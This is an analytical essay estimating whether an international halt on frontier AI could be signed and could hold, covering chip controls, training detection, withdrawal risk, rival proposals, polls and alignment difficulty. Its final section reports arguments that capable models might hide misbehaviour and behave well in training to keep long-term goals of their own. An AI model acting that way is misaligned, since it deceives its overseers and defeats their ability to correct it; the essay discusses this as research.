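The incident channel could provide smaller clues before then. If either government used it to report an accident that embarrassed its own companies, that government would be giving something up to reduce a shared danger, which neither has done so far. If the channel stays unstaffed after another serious incident, the sceptics will have the better explanation.

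How leaders describe the danger is also evidence of whether they would agree to a halt. Saying that AI should stay under human control is weak evidence, because almost any politician can say it. It would be much stronger evidence if an American or Chinese president told voters or party members that their own country's AI could kill them, and that winning the race would not make them safe.

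## Estimating whether a halt would hold

After signing, the United States and China would have to prevent forbidden training in their own countries, in each other's and everywhere else. P(D|H) is the chance that they would keep doing so until the members jointly lifted the halt, and the critics think it is low.

### Why chips are the main lever

Building advanced AI takes researchers, data, algorithms and a very large number of specialised chips. Governments have little hope of controlling the algorithms, which fit on a memory stick, but chips are physical goods, and few companies can make the advanced ones. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the most advanced processors, and only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. A factory for such chips would be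 too large and complex to build in secret today. If tracking the chips failed, governments could stop production by closing a handful of plants.

Training the most advanced models is also hard to hide. The Berkeley statistician William Fithian estimates in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. The Texas site is larger than Central Park.

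China has far fewer AI chips than the United States. The Hudson Institute cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, compared with about 6.9 million for the United States. But smugglers have evaded American export controls before. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that Huawei allegedly bought more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. This is weaker evidence against a halt holding than it seems, because the Chinese government wants the chips. If it sincerely supported a halt, its police would be trying to stop the smugglers too.

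The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* objects that no single regulator controls the AI race. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models, and Anthropic pointed out that people could already reproduce the flagged vulnerability in rival systems. This is a good argument against one government acting on one company, but a weaker one against limits on chips, which Anthropic's rivals also need.

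### MIRI's draft agreement

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is based on these facts. It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that chips perform, and sets two thresholds.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
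| Owning chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s | Only in monitored facilities |

The upper threshold is low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so training it again would be illegal. If each chip used for Astra did 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, five months of training on 100,000 chips would take about 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the threshold.

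Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the same assumed speed, they would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but only a week to reach 10²². A small company could therefore break a 10²² FLOP cap in a back room, but would find it hard to break a 10²⁴ cap.

Governments would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity data, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. They would then move the chips into monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Officials would track new chips from the factory onward. People could still use the chips for inference, which means running a finished model to answer questions or do work.

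The draft also bans research that would make general AI more capable or the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. Approved training runs could use only familiar methods, and inspectors would treat an unfamiliar one as evidence of illegal research. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, the members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, then move on to disrupting the project.

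Scher and colleagues say the political will for their plan does not exist. In 2025 they thought the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then, but that progress in AI could change that. They also expect that leaders will at some point have to weigh the risk that a secret project will succeed against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

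Delay makes a halt harder to maintain because, as *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out, limits on training matter less once somebody has trained a dangerous system. A forecaster should therefore give an agreement signed in 2031 a lower chance of holding than one signed today.

### Secret projects

A government could cheat in a declared data centre by training a model while claiming to serve customers. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a way to catch this with an electricity meter. In ordinary training, thousands of chips repeat the same cycle of work in step, which gives their power use a rhythm. The detector looks for that rhythm and catches most long runs within a day, even when the operator tries to disguise them. Its one weak point is that an operator can vary the amount of real work in each cycle, which a competent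 cheat would presumably do.

If the two governments didn't trust the meters, they could switch their chips off and let each other's inspectors confirm it. But as *The Closing Window* notes, they would lose the economic benefits of running existing AI. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the two countries can keep cooperating if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the agreement. Good meters would therefore make the halt more popular as well as safer.

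Much of this equipment doesn't exist in finished form. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of many possible checks. A "medium" rating means fewer than 200 experts could probably develop the missing technology in a year. But the ratings assume political will on the scale of America's response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the paper calls its assumptions "very optimistic" and its confidence in most of the estimates low. The summary of Scher's talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* also says some of the methods may not be feasible.

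Human inspectors might substitute for equipment. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes putting American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading AI companies, where they could read messages, code and records of computing use. They would probably notice a forbidden research programme at OpenAI. But they would also see the company's trade secrets, and they could do nothing about an undeclared laboratory.

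*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a country could cheat by doing the research on a small secret cluster and the training on a large monitored one. The rule about familiar methods should catch some of this. Checks on monitored chips can't catch a country that does both in secret, but that country would need enough hidden chips for the training, so the halt is safest while dangerous training takes a great many chips.

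The number of chips in the world matters too. *Agreements Have a Clock* finds that if countries keep adding computing power during a halt, the time a cheat would need to reach the old frontier keeps shrinking, even if everyone has honoured the halt so far. Suppose a secret run on a fixed share of a country's chips would take a year when the halt begins. If the country's computing power doubles annually, the same run started two years later would take three months, and inspectors would have a quarter of the time to notice it.

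In the Iran nuclear negotiations, "breakout time" meant how long Iran would need to make enough material for a bomb. *AI Breakout Time* applies the idea to AI and argues that halting at a higher capability threshold leaves less warning, because today's models already help researchers build the next ones. The last fifth of the way to a dangerous system would therefore go faster than the fifth before it.

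### States that never join

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together but did not enforce the pause on other countries, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

But catching up with developers who have halted is easier than moving past them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six or seven months behind the United States, but 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models and adopt techniques that American companies have already tested. If the leading companies stopped, a follower could catch up but would then have to develop and test new techniques itself. Countries with fewer researchers than China should find this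 even harder, and they would have to do it without new chips from TSMC.

For the first few years, non-members are probably a smaller danger to a halt than a member that cheats or leaves. They become a much larger danger if algorithms improve enough that they need only a few thousand old chips.

### Better algorithms

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer calculations. Scher and colleagues use a historical rate of threefold a year. At that rate, if a treaty set its threshold 100 times below the amount of computing needed for a dangerous system, the gap would shrink to 33 times after one year, 11 after two and about 4 after three, and would close after 4.2 years. An M-fold gap lasts log M ÷ log r years if efficiency improves r-fold a year.

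The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues, which found that the computing needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The ends of that interval give the higher and lower rates below.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | A gap of 100 times lasts | A gap of 1,000 times lasts |
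|---|---|---|
| 5.3-fold (halving every 5 months) | 2.8 years | 4.2 years |
| Threefold | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 1.8-fold (halving every 14 months) | 7.8 years | 11.6 years |

The last column may be closer to MIRI's proposal. If danger begins above Astra's level, the rough calculation above puts a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP at least a thousand times below the danger level. But nobody knows where danger begins, and a cheater could save a lot of computing by improving an existing model instead of training one from scratch. The study's data also end in 2023, before companies began training models to reason at length, so the current rate could be outside the range.

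Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite Ho's estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, which is nearly two years of ordinary progress at once. A steady threefold gain a year would give governments time to see the limit approaching, but a discovery like the transformer might give them hardly any.

A halt would probably slow these gains. Most of the people who produce them work for companies that would no longer have a legal use for the gains, and investors would stop paying for the work. Researchers also need large experiments to test whether an idea that helps a small model also helps a big one, and the treaty would ban those experiments. If the yearly gain fell to 1.5-fold, a 100-fold gap would last 11 years, and at 1.2-fold it would last 25 years.

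However, AI itself could make a halt harder to maintain. A model that people may legally run can suggest better algorithms, and running one takes relatively few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* considers using automatic filters to check people's requests to AI systems and the systems' outputs. This would give high confidence only if the filters covered virtually all the relevant clusters.

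These numbers are the best support for Carlsmith's doubt that a halt could last several decades while countries might be improving their algorithms in secret. Proponents reply that governments can lower the thresholds as efficiency improves and restrict the research that improves it.

Lowering the thresholds works for a while. *How to Catch a GPU* finds that acquiring chips outside the agreement gets easier as the number needed falls, but that there is no particular cluster size at which tracking breaks down. Lowering them would not be enough, however, after ten years of threefold annual gains. To keep the same safety margin, governments would have to cut the upper threshold by a factor of about 59,000, from 10²⁴ FLOP to 1.7 × 10¹⁹, which one H100 could perform in about five hours. Scher and colleagues accept that if the trend continued, consumer computers would eventually become dangerous,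 and think it would be wrong to monitor them.

Over several decades, the reply therefore depends almost entirely on the research ban. With a starting gap of 100 times, a fixed threshold would last thirty years only if secret and open research together improved efficiency by no more than about 17% a year. That would be an extraordinary slowdown, so Carlsmith's doubt seems right for a halt of that length. For a ten-year halt, the limit is 58% a year, which is demanding but believable if most of the field stops.

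### The hardwired pause

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a different way to limit computing power. Under their "hardwired pause", factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models. They would instead make inference-only chips, which could run approved models but would be useless in practice for training. As the new chips became available, governments would phase out the old ones. Three of the researchers claim in Mint that such a pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient.

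The proposal has an advantage over MIRI's draft, which leaves training-capable chips in place and relies on inspectors to watch them. Under a hardwired pause, countries could keep building data centres without shortening the time a cheater would need, because the new chips would be useless for cheating. Customers would still get faster and cheaper AI, so fewer businesses would have a reason to campaign against the pause.

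Chips of this kind already exist, but only for small models. Taalas's HC1 has Meta's Llama 3.1 8B built permanently into its circuits. That model has 8 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model. The HC1 runs it about 48 times as fast as Nvidia's chips, and a different model needs a new chip, according to Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026). Even this chip isn't completely fixed, because it accepts adapters, small sets of extra numbers that adjust how the model behaves. A treaty would therefore need rules for adapters as well as for chips.

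The old chips are a bigger problem. Fithian points out that businesses leave long paper trails when they buy such expensive equipment, and he thinks governments could find and register the vast majority of the chips. But 100,000 chips, enough to train Astra, are only about 1.5% of the 6.9 million that the United States may produce in 2026 alone. A census that found 98% of those could still miss enough to train another Astra. The missing chips would probably be scattered among many owners, and anyone who gathered them in one place would need as much electricity as a small city. This makes the plan safer than it would seem from the percentage alone, but only as long as a dangerous training run needs that many chips.

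Efficiency gains therefore threaten this plan too. If they continued at threefold a year, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would take two chips in ten years, or fewer than 300 at the slower 1.8-fold rate. The run would still need more than 10,000 chips only if the yearly gain stayed below about 26%. A dangerous system might need ten times as much computing as Astra, which would allow a yearly gain of up to about 58%, as in the earlier example. Either way, the plan could plausibly hold for a decade only if the pause slowed research a great deal.

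Two features of the plan might instead speed up research. Very fast inference chips would let approved models do more work, including developing better algorithms. The three researchers also suggest "scientific preserves", where people could use training-capable chips for declared and transparent research. If that research found a more efficient way to train AI, people running a secret project could read about it.

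The claim of a decade also rests on a political assumption. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and co-author, told Nautilus that they studied only the case where the United States and China both want to pause if each can be confident that the other is pausing too. According to the summary in Mint, there is reason to expect both to continue, because a country that cheated might gain quickly but would lose the benefits of future cooperation, though leaders may lack the patience. A decade is therefore an estimate of how long the controls could work if both governments kept wanting them, and P(D|H) has to include the chance that one government stops wanting them.

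### Withdrawal after a change of government

A government can also leave an agreement openly, though cheating gets more attention. In 2002 the United States withdrew from its 1972 treaty with Moscow on missile defences. In 2018 Trump left the Iran nuclear deal, which the Obama administration had negotiated less than three years earlier. The following year he left the 1987 missile treaty that Reagan had signed, after accusing Russia of breaking it.

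Those three agreements lasted about 64 years in total before the United States left them, an exit rate of nearly 5% a year. This base rate is too pessimistic because it counts only agreements that ended. The 1963 test ban and the treaties on nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and chemical weapons add about 200 years without an American or Russian exit, lowering the rate to just over 1%. That is probably too optimistic, because the great powers gave up little they badly wanted under those treaties, and Moscow secretly broke one of them while remaining a member.

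A halt would strain its members more than most arms treaties do. A ten-year halt would span at least two American presidential elections, and some of the winners might not share the fear that led to the signing. Success could also weaken that fear, because if the halt prevented every disaster, a new president could cite the lack of disasters as evidence that the danger had been exaggerated. Meanwhile, scientists would complain about the medicines they could have had without the halt.

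The treaty can make leaving less attractive. Scher and colleagues note that if countries dismantled their AI chips and the factories that make them, a government that left might need a decade or more to rebuild, giving the others time to respond. Their proposal keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI. The hardwired pause falls in between. A country that left would have few chips capable of training, but its factories would still be running and could probably switch back to making them within a few years.

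Suppliers would switch back sooner for Washington than for Beijing, because most of them are in the United States or countries friendly to it. China would therefore risk more by relying on an American promise. It might insist on keeping some chips of its own as insurance, which would make the pause easier to break.

### How likely a halt is to hold

The estimate depends heavily on the length of the halt. The table combines the two exit rates from past treaties with invented probabilities that nobody inside or outside the agreement secretly evades the halt. The sceptic assumes that efficiency keeps improving quickly, and the proponent assumes that the research ban mostly works.

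| | Sceptic, 10 years | Proponent, 10 years | Sceptic, 30 years | Proponent, 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither power withdraws (5% or 1% a year) | 60% | 90% | 21% | 74% |
| Nobody gets around the halt, given that both stay | 50% | 90% | 10% | 60% |
| The halt holds | 30% | 81% | 2% | 44% |

A forecaster with no strong view could reasonably put P(D|H) at about 50% for a ten-year halt and about 10% to 20% for a thirty-year one. The ten-year figure is much higher than the chance of getting a halt in the first place, because two governments frightened enough to sign would probably spend heavily on inspectors and keep looking for cheats. It applies if the forecaster expects people to solve alignment within a decade of the signing. The thirty-year figure applies if the plan is to wait until humans can be made smarter, unless that happens much sooner than Carlsmith expects.

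## How the breadth of a halt changes its odds

Those estimates assumed a strict halt like MIRI's, with a low compute threshold and a ban on research. Governments could agree to a much weaker halt, which would be easier to sign but perhaps harder to keep. Two forecasters who give a halt 2% and 20% chances may simply have different treaties in mind.

### The choices behind every proposal

Negotiators have to decide what to stop. They could ban superintelligence alone, all training above a compute threshold, research that makes AI more capable, or the production of advanced chips. They also have to decide whom the agreement binds, how long it lasts, and whether a developer can ever get permission to continue.

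The pause letter of March 2023 called for all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't stop quickly. The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025 instead called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". Senator Sanders quoted both in support of a bill he introduced in March 2026 (*Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section*, 2026). The bill would stop the construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed a safety law.

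*A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2024) proposes preventing superintelligence for 20 years. It also proposes banning some AI abilities that could lead to superintelligence, such as improving other AI, and requiring licences for large training runs.

### Plan A and Plan S

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, published a more detailed proposal. *AI 2040* is a scenario that lays out the nonprofit's recommendations for governments, called Plan A. In the scenario, Plan A delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

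The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, sets out its steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China take joint control of the supply of AI chips and move nearly all existing chips into data centres that both can audit. Companies keep training AI there, up to a capability ceiling that the two governments raise together. Development stops in the mid-2030s at systems about as able as the greatest human geniuses, which then work on alignment inside heavily guarded data centres. When people are very certain that they have aligned AI, around 2040 in the story, they let it take over some powers of government, including control of nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows.

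Plan A is a slowdown for its first few years. It becomes a global halt only in the mid-2030s, when both countries stop short of superintelligence.

Plan S, short for "Shut It All Down", is one of the alternatives in the same scenario. It would stop the training of new frontier models and research into better algorithms worldwide, but people could keep using existing AI. One of the authors wrote in reply to a reader that Plan S was a serious proposal and "might even be better than Plan A". *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that they don't recommend it because they think it would be unstable and hard to get support for. Alexander argues that if the members of an agreement did nothing for fifty years it would probably collapse, so they should aim to finish within a decade or two.

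The project's forecasters put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5% to 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, gives a roughly 15% chance that it would end in total catastrophe. Combining these figures gives a 4% to 17% chance that the plan happens and avoids total catastrophe. The figures are guesses by people who want the plan to happen, and they are of little use for estimating the odds of Plan S or of MIRI's treaty.

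### The Sanders bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar unveiled in September 2026, would bind only one country but forbid a great deal. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. After that, companies would need approval before releasing a system to the public. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

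The superintelligence ban proposed by Casar and Sanders could supply the American part of a global halt, but would not be a global halt by itself. The bill tells the American government to seek agreements that ban superintelligence everywhere. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the AI industry, object to a mandatory American pause without such an agreement.

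The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. On 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, covered AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that several products already on sale fit this definition. By 23 September, the definition covered AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, according to the press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also cover AI that could disempower humanity.

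The bill is still broader than its title suggests. Roll Call reports that it also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to deceive humans. Existing AI models have that capacity, so this clause could forbid much of today's AI, depending on how officials tested for it, although Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems.

| Proposal | What stops | Who is bound | How long | Route to approval |
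|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | Training beyond GPT-4 | All AI labs | At least six months | None specified |
| Superintelligence Statement, 2025 | Superintelligence | Not specified | Until the conditions are met | Scientific consensus and public support |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2024 | Superintelligence and some abilities leading to it | All countries, by treaty | 20 years | Licences for less capable AI |
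| Plan A, 2026 | AI above a rising ceiling | United States and China, then others | Superintelligence arrives about 2040 | Both governments raise the ceiling |
| Plan S, 2026 | Frontier training and research on algorithms | All countries | Open-ended | None at first |
| Sanders bill, 2026 | Superintelligence and its "precursors"; advanced AI for a time | United States | Permanent for superintelligence | Federal approval for other advanced AI |

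MIRI's draft treaty is closest to Plan S, although it has a route to approval.

### The price of a narrow halt

A ban on superintelligence alone costs the least, since nobody has one to give up. A politician could support the ban without closing anything.

A ban on superintelligence alone is also very hard to enforce as written. Critics cited in *Superintelligence ban*, an encyclopedia article, object that no precise line separates advanced general AI from superintelligence. Even if there were one, developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, so inspectors who waited for proof of superintelligence could be too late to act. A workable ban therefore has to stop developers some distance before the line by limiting training, research or chips, which brings back most of the opponents the narrow wording was meant to avoid.

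A ban on all frontier training also requires inspectors to show only that somebody is training a frontier model, whereas a moving ceiling like Plan A's requires them to measure how capable the model is. Its developer has a reason to make it look weaker than it is. Counting the calculations used in training is easier than measuring capability, at least until better algorithms make a limit based on that count too loose.

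Research is the hardest thing to police. A critic replying to the launch of *AI 2040* argued that Plan A leaves researchers free to publish ideas, so someone could discover and release a method for building superhuman AI on modest hardware. He wanted penalties for spreading such knowledge. One of the authors answered that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to them if there were political will for them. The scenario does include measures to slow algorithmic progress, including making research public so that companies gain less from a discovery.

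Governments could go further and dismantle the factories that make advanced chips, which nobody could easily rebuild in secret. But every industry that uses advanced chips would have a reason to fight the plan, and any hidden chips would become more valuable. One *AI 2040* author thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but pointed out that a secret project with 100,000 chips might give its owner a much larger advantage if everyone else had stopped.

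Broad halts provoke opposition. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would give up the American lead in AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Plan A tries to win over the same opponents by letting companies keep selling AI, offering China an enforced tie in a race it is losing, and giving other countries a share of the wealth. Boaz Barak of OpenAI does not agree with all of Plan A, but he called it very thoughtful and praised its emphasis on sharing information.

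One potential ally didn't endorse Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, had called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi three weeks earlier. He praised the bill's sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but said the issue needed "a more measured approach." But several employees of AI companies did endorse the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who thinks extinction or something similar is the most likely result of the current path.

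A shorter halt also requires less sacrifice, but it can be nearly worthless. A six-month pause would probably hold, because few governments would bother to cheat for so small a gain. But the world would be almost as unprepared at the end as at the beginning, so e, the chance of a safe exit, would be barely higher than a, the chance of solving alignment without a lasting halt. By the formula a + hd(e − a), even a pause that was certain to happen and hold would then add almost nothing to a.

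### What the public supports

Polls in the United States and Britain find majorities for both narrow and broad restrictions.

| Poll | Sample | Proposal | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | 20,810 American adults | A six-month pause on some kinds of AI development | 69% |
| Rethink Priorities, spring 2023 | 2,444 American adults | A pause on AI research | 51% |
| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | A law making developers prove AI is safe before release | 87% |
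| The same poll | The same people | A ban on developing AI smarter than humans | 60% |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 American adults | No superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or none ever | 64% |

The British poll gives the best comparison of breadth, because the same people answered both questions. The outright ban had 27 points less support than the safety requirement, but a clear majority still favoured it. The two American polls of 2023 show a smaller gap, and the wording probably caused some of it. YouGov first told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the pause letter, citing "profound risks to society and humanity". Rethink Priorities, a research group, used a more neutral introduction and thought this might explain its lower figure.

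The 64% in the last row includes both people who would accept superhuman AI once it is safe and people who never want it, so it is good evidence of public support for the condition in the Superintelligence Statement but not for Sanders's permanent ban. Campaigners for restrictions also paid for that poll and the British one, and probably chose questions they expected to get favorable answers.

None of these polls measured how much people cared. In 2013 about 90% of Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers, but a bill to extend the checks failed in the Senate. Some opponents would change their vote over gun control, while most supporters had other priorities. A halt could easily have the same problem, with broad but weak support from voters and intense opposition from companies and investors.

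The pollsters also didn't tell people what they might lose under a ban. Someone who supports a ban in a survey might change their mind if they expected it to shrink their pension or delay a treatment they needed. It would be better to name a specific loss and ask whether the person would still vote for a candidate who imposed it. American and British polls also don't show what China's leaders would accept.

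People can also support the same restriction for different reasons. A poll reported by the Los Angeles Times found that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier. Those people might support a moratorium on data centres because of the power and water they use. Their support could help pass it, but some would withdraw that support if companies ran the centres more cleanly, even if superintelligence was no safer.

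### A step towards a broad halt, or a substitute for one

Supporters of partial measures argue that governments can sign something modest and strengthen it later. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, thinks a badly executed version of Plan A could grow into a better one, because verification and transparency would achieve a lot by themselves. Inspectors with two years' experience counting chips can enforce a stricter limit more easily than new inspectors can.

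Soares makes a different argument for Plan A. He doubts it would work as written, because he expects people who work on alignment with AI's help to settle on wrong answers. But he thinks the attempt might produce evidence that convinces world leaders to switch to Plan S, which he believes "has a shot".

The opposite worry is that a modest agreement removes the pressure for a serious one. Leaders can announce that they have dealt with AI, voters can lose interest, and companies can say the new rules need time to work. For example, the 1963 test ban ended most of the fallout that had frightened the public, and the United States and the Soviet Union each conducted more nuclear tests after it than before.

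The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, became stricter over time. In 1987 its members agreed only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, but three years later they agreed to phase them out completely. The protocol required regular scientific reviews and let members tighten existing limits without ratifying a new treaty. Substitutes also kept down the cost of the stricter limits.

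A narrow AI agreement would probably fall between these cases. Negotiators could copy the reviews and the simple procedure for tightening limits, but they couldn't give AI companies an equally profitable substitute for more capable AI. They might do better to write the later limits into the original treaty, so that the limits would tighten unless members acted to stop them.

### A narrower halt that is easier to sign

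The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a broad halt has a 4% chance of being signed in time and a 50% chance of holding if it is. A narrower halt is more likely to be signed in time, at 12%, but less likely to hold, at 25%. Suppose also that a halt that holds has a 50% chance of ending safely, and that alignment has a 2% chance of being solved in time without a halt.

| | Broad | Narrow | Narrow, with a badly placed line |
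|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 4% | 12% | 12% |
| Holds, if signed | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Signed and holds | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| Ends safely, if it holds | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Chance of a good outcome, including alignment without a lasting halt | 2.96% | 3.44% | 2.84% |

The narrow halt does better in the second column because tripling the first probability outweighs halving the next. But that column assumes both halts are equally likely to end safely. In the last column, everyone obeys the treaty, but there is a 40% chance that an AI it permits turns out to be dangerous. This lowers the narrow halt's chance of ending safely from 50% to 30%, which makes the broad halt slightly better. With these numbers, the narrow halt is better only if its chance of ending safely is above 34%.

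The signing figures can also show how much political will a narrow agreement might use up. Leaders who would sign the broad halt would presumably sign the narrow one too, so the 12% includes the 4%. If campaigners ask only for the narrow halt, the chance of an agreement rises by 8 percentage points. A quarter of those extra agreements hold, which adds 2 points to the chance of a lasting halt. In the other 4% of cases, leaders sign a weaker agreement than they would have accepted, which lowers that chance by 1 point. Overall, the chance of a lasting halt rises from 2% to 3%. If members later broadened the agreement in half of the cases where they would have signed the broad one at the start, it would rise to 3.5%.

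Campaigners could instead ask for the broad halt first and settle for the narrow one if leaders refuse. At best, this gives 4% × 50% plus 8% × 25%, or 4%. But the first demand could drive away people like Steinhauser, who want an agreement but not a ban. If it halved the chance of the fallback, from 8% to 4%, the total would fall to 3%, no better than asking for the narrow halt from the start.

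## Arguments about how hard alignment is, and how to put odds on it

In the last example, researchers had an illustrative 2% chance of solving alignment in time without a halt. People who have worked on the problem for years would put the real chance anywhere from below 1% to well above 50%. That range of opinion is wider than the one on whether governments will sign a treaty.

The case for a halt depends heavily on the odds of solving alignment in time. When readers questioned MIRI's strategy update, a MIRI employee replied that government intervention would look much less attractive if researchers seemed likely to succeed in time. But MIRI describes the odds only in words. MIRI (2024) called an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments suspended frontier research. If that means 90%, the chance of solving alignment in time could be as high as 10%. If it means 99.9%,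 the chance is at most 0.1%, and a halt with a 1% chance of working would be at least ten times as likely.

### The first system able to take over

According to Kraus's review of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment to three kinds of engineering. A fault in a space probe may appear only after launch, when nobody can reach it. A nuclear reactor can run out of control faster than its operators can react. Computer security has to withstand an opponent who looks for cases nobody thought of, and in alignment that opponent might be the AI itself. They conclude that we can learn little about an AI that could kill everyone from testing one too weak to do so, just as a probe that works on Earth may fail near Mars.

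Kraus doubts that there will be such a clean break between the two. There might be one if AI improved suddenly, as intelligence did between chimpanzees and humans, but if it improves in small steps, each system will resemble the one before. Even then, some system will be the first that could take over if it tried, and if its developers are wrong about that one, they may not get another attempt.

The odds depend heavily on how much AI changes from one generation to the next. Suppose developers have to align three dangerous generations in a row before they have systems they can rely on. If methods that worked on one generation have a 95% chance of working on the next, the chance of succeeding all three times is 86%. If the generations differ so much that the methods have only a 50% chance of working each time, it falls to 12.5%. This argument gives an estimate near zero only if the jumps between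 generations are very large or there are many of them.

Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, explains why alignment methods might stop working even if progress is smooth. He thinks current models are mostly well aligned. For now, people can read what models do, recognise bad behaviour and train it away, but they won't be able to do so reliably once the work is too complicated to follow. Misaligned models may also get better at hiding. Today they tend to behave like science-fiction villains and write their plans where people can read them. A more capable model could instead act as it thinks a real superintelligence would.

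Hubinger worries most about training AI on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company. This kind of training rewards gathering money and influence. Enough of it could produce a system with long-term goals of its own, which would have a reason to behave well during training so that nobody changed those goals. Training would then have no bad behaviour to correct. In November 2025 he thought companies had done little of this training, and that their models' good behaviour was therefore weak evidence about what would happen when they did more.

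At the start of 2024 he had estimated the odds of three ways training could go wrong. He gave a 5% to 10% chance that simply training larger models to predict text would be a catastrophic problem. He gave 10% to 15% for reinforcement learning (training by reward) that brings out misaligned characters in a model, and 20% to 25% for reinforcement learning on long tasks. By late 2025 he had cut the estimate for text prediction to between 1% and 5%. If the three problems are independent and the other two estimates haven't changed, the chance of at least one is about 29% to 39%. If the problems tend to happen together, that chance could be as low as 20% to 25%. Neither range includes the separate difficulty of supervising systems smarter than their supervisors.

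### Few people working on the central difficulties

MIRI thinks most alignment research avoids the core difficulties or assumes them away. That lowers the odds of success today but is also a reason to think more work would help.

One reader of MIRI's update guessed that only 10 to 20 people had tried an original approach to alignment, many of them from similar backgrounds. The reader compared them to the physicists who spent decades looking for the ether because they all wrongly assumed that light needed a medium to travel through. If each new approach independently has a 1% chance of working, there is an 86% chance that 15 approaches would all fail, so their failure is little evidence that the problem is hopeless. With 200 such approaches, there is an 87% chance that at least one works.

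However, two hundred researchers who learned the subject from the same few people wouldn't produce 200 independent approaches. Researchers also disagree about which difficulties are central. Hubinger counts supervising smarter systems among them, and Anthropic's alignment team spent much of 2025 on that problem. If he is right, the field is less neglected than MIRI thinks, although it could still be too small.

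### Telling real progress from apparent progress

Yudkowsky doubts that more researchers would help, because he thinks academic institutions can't tell real alignment work from bogus work, in which case more money would mostly produce more papers. Engineers find out that a bridge design is bad when the bridge falls down, but there is no superintelligence to test a theory on, so a researcher with a bad theory of superintelligence can publish it, win grants and train students without ever learning that it's wrong.

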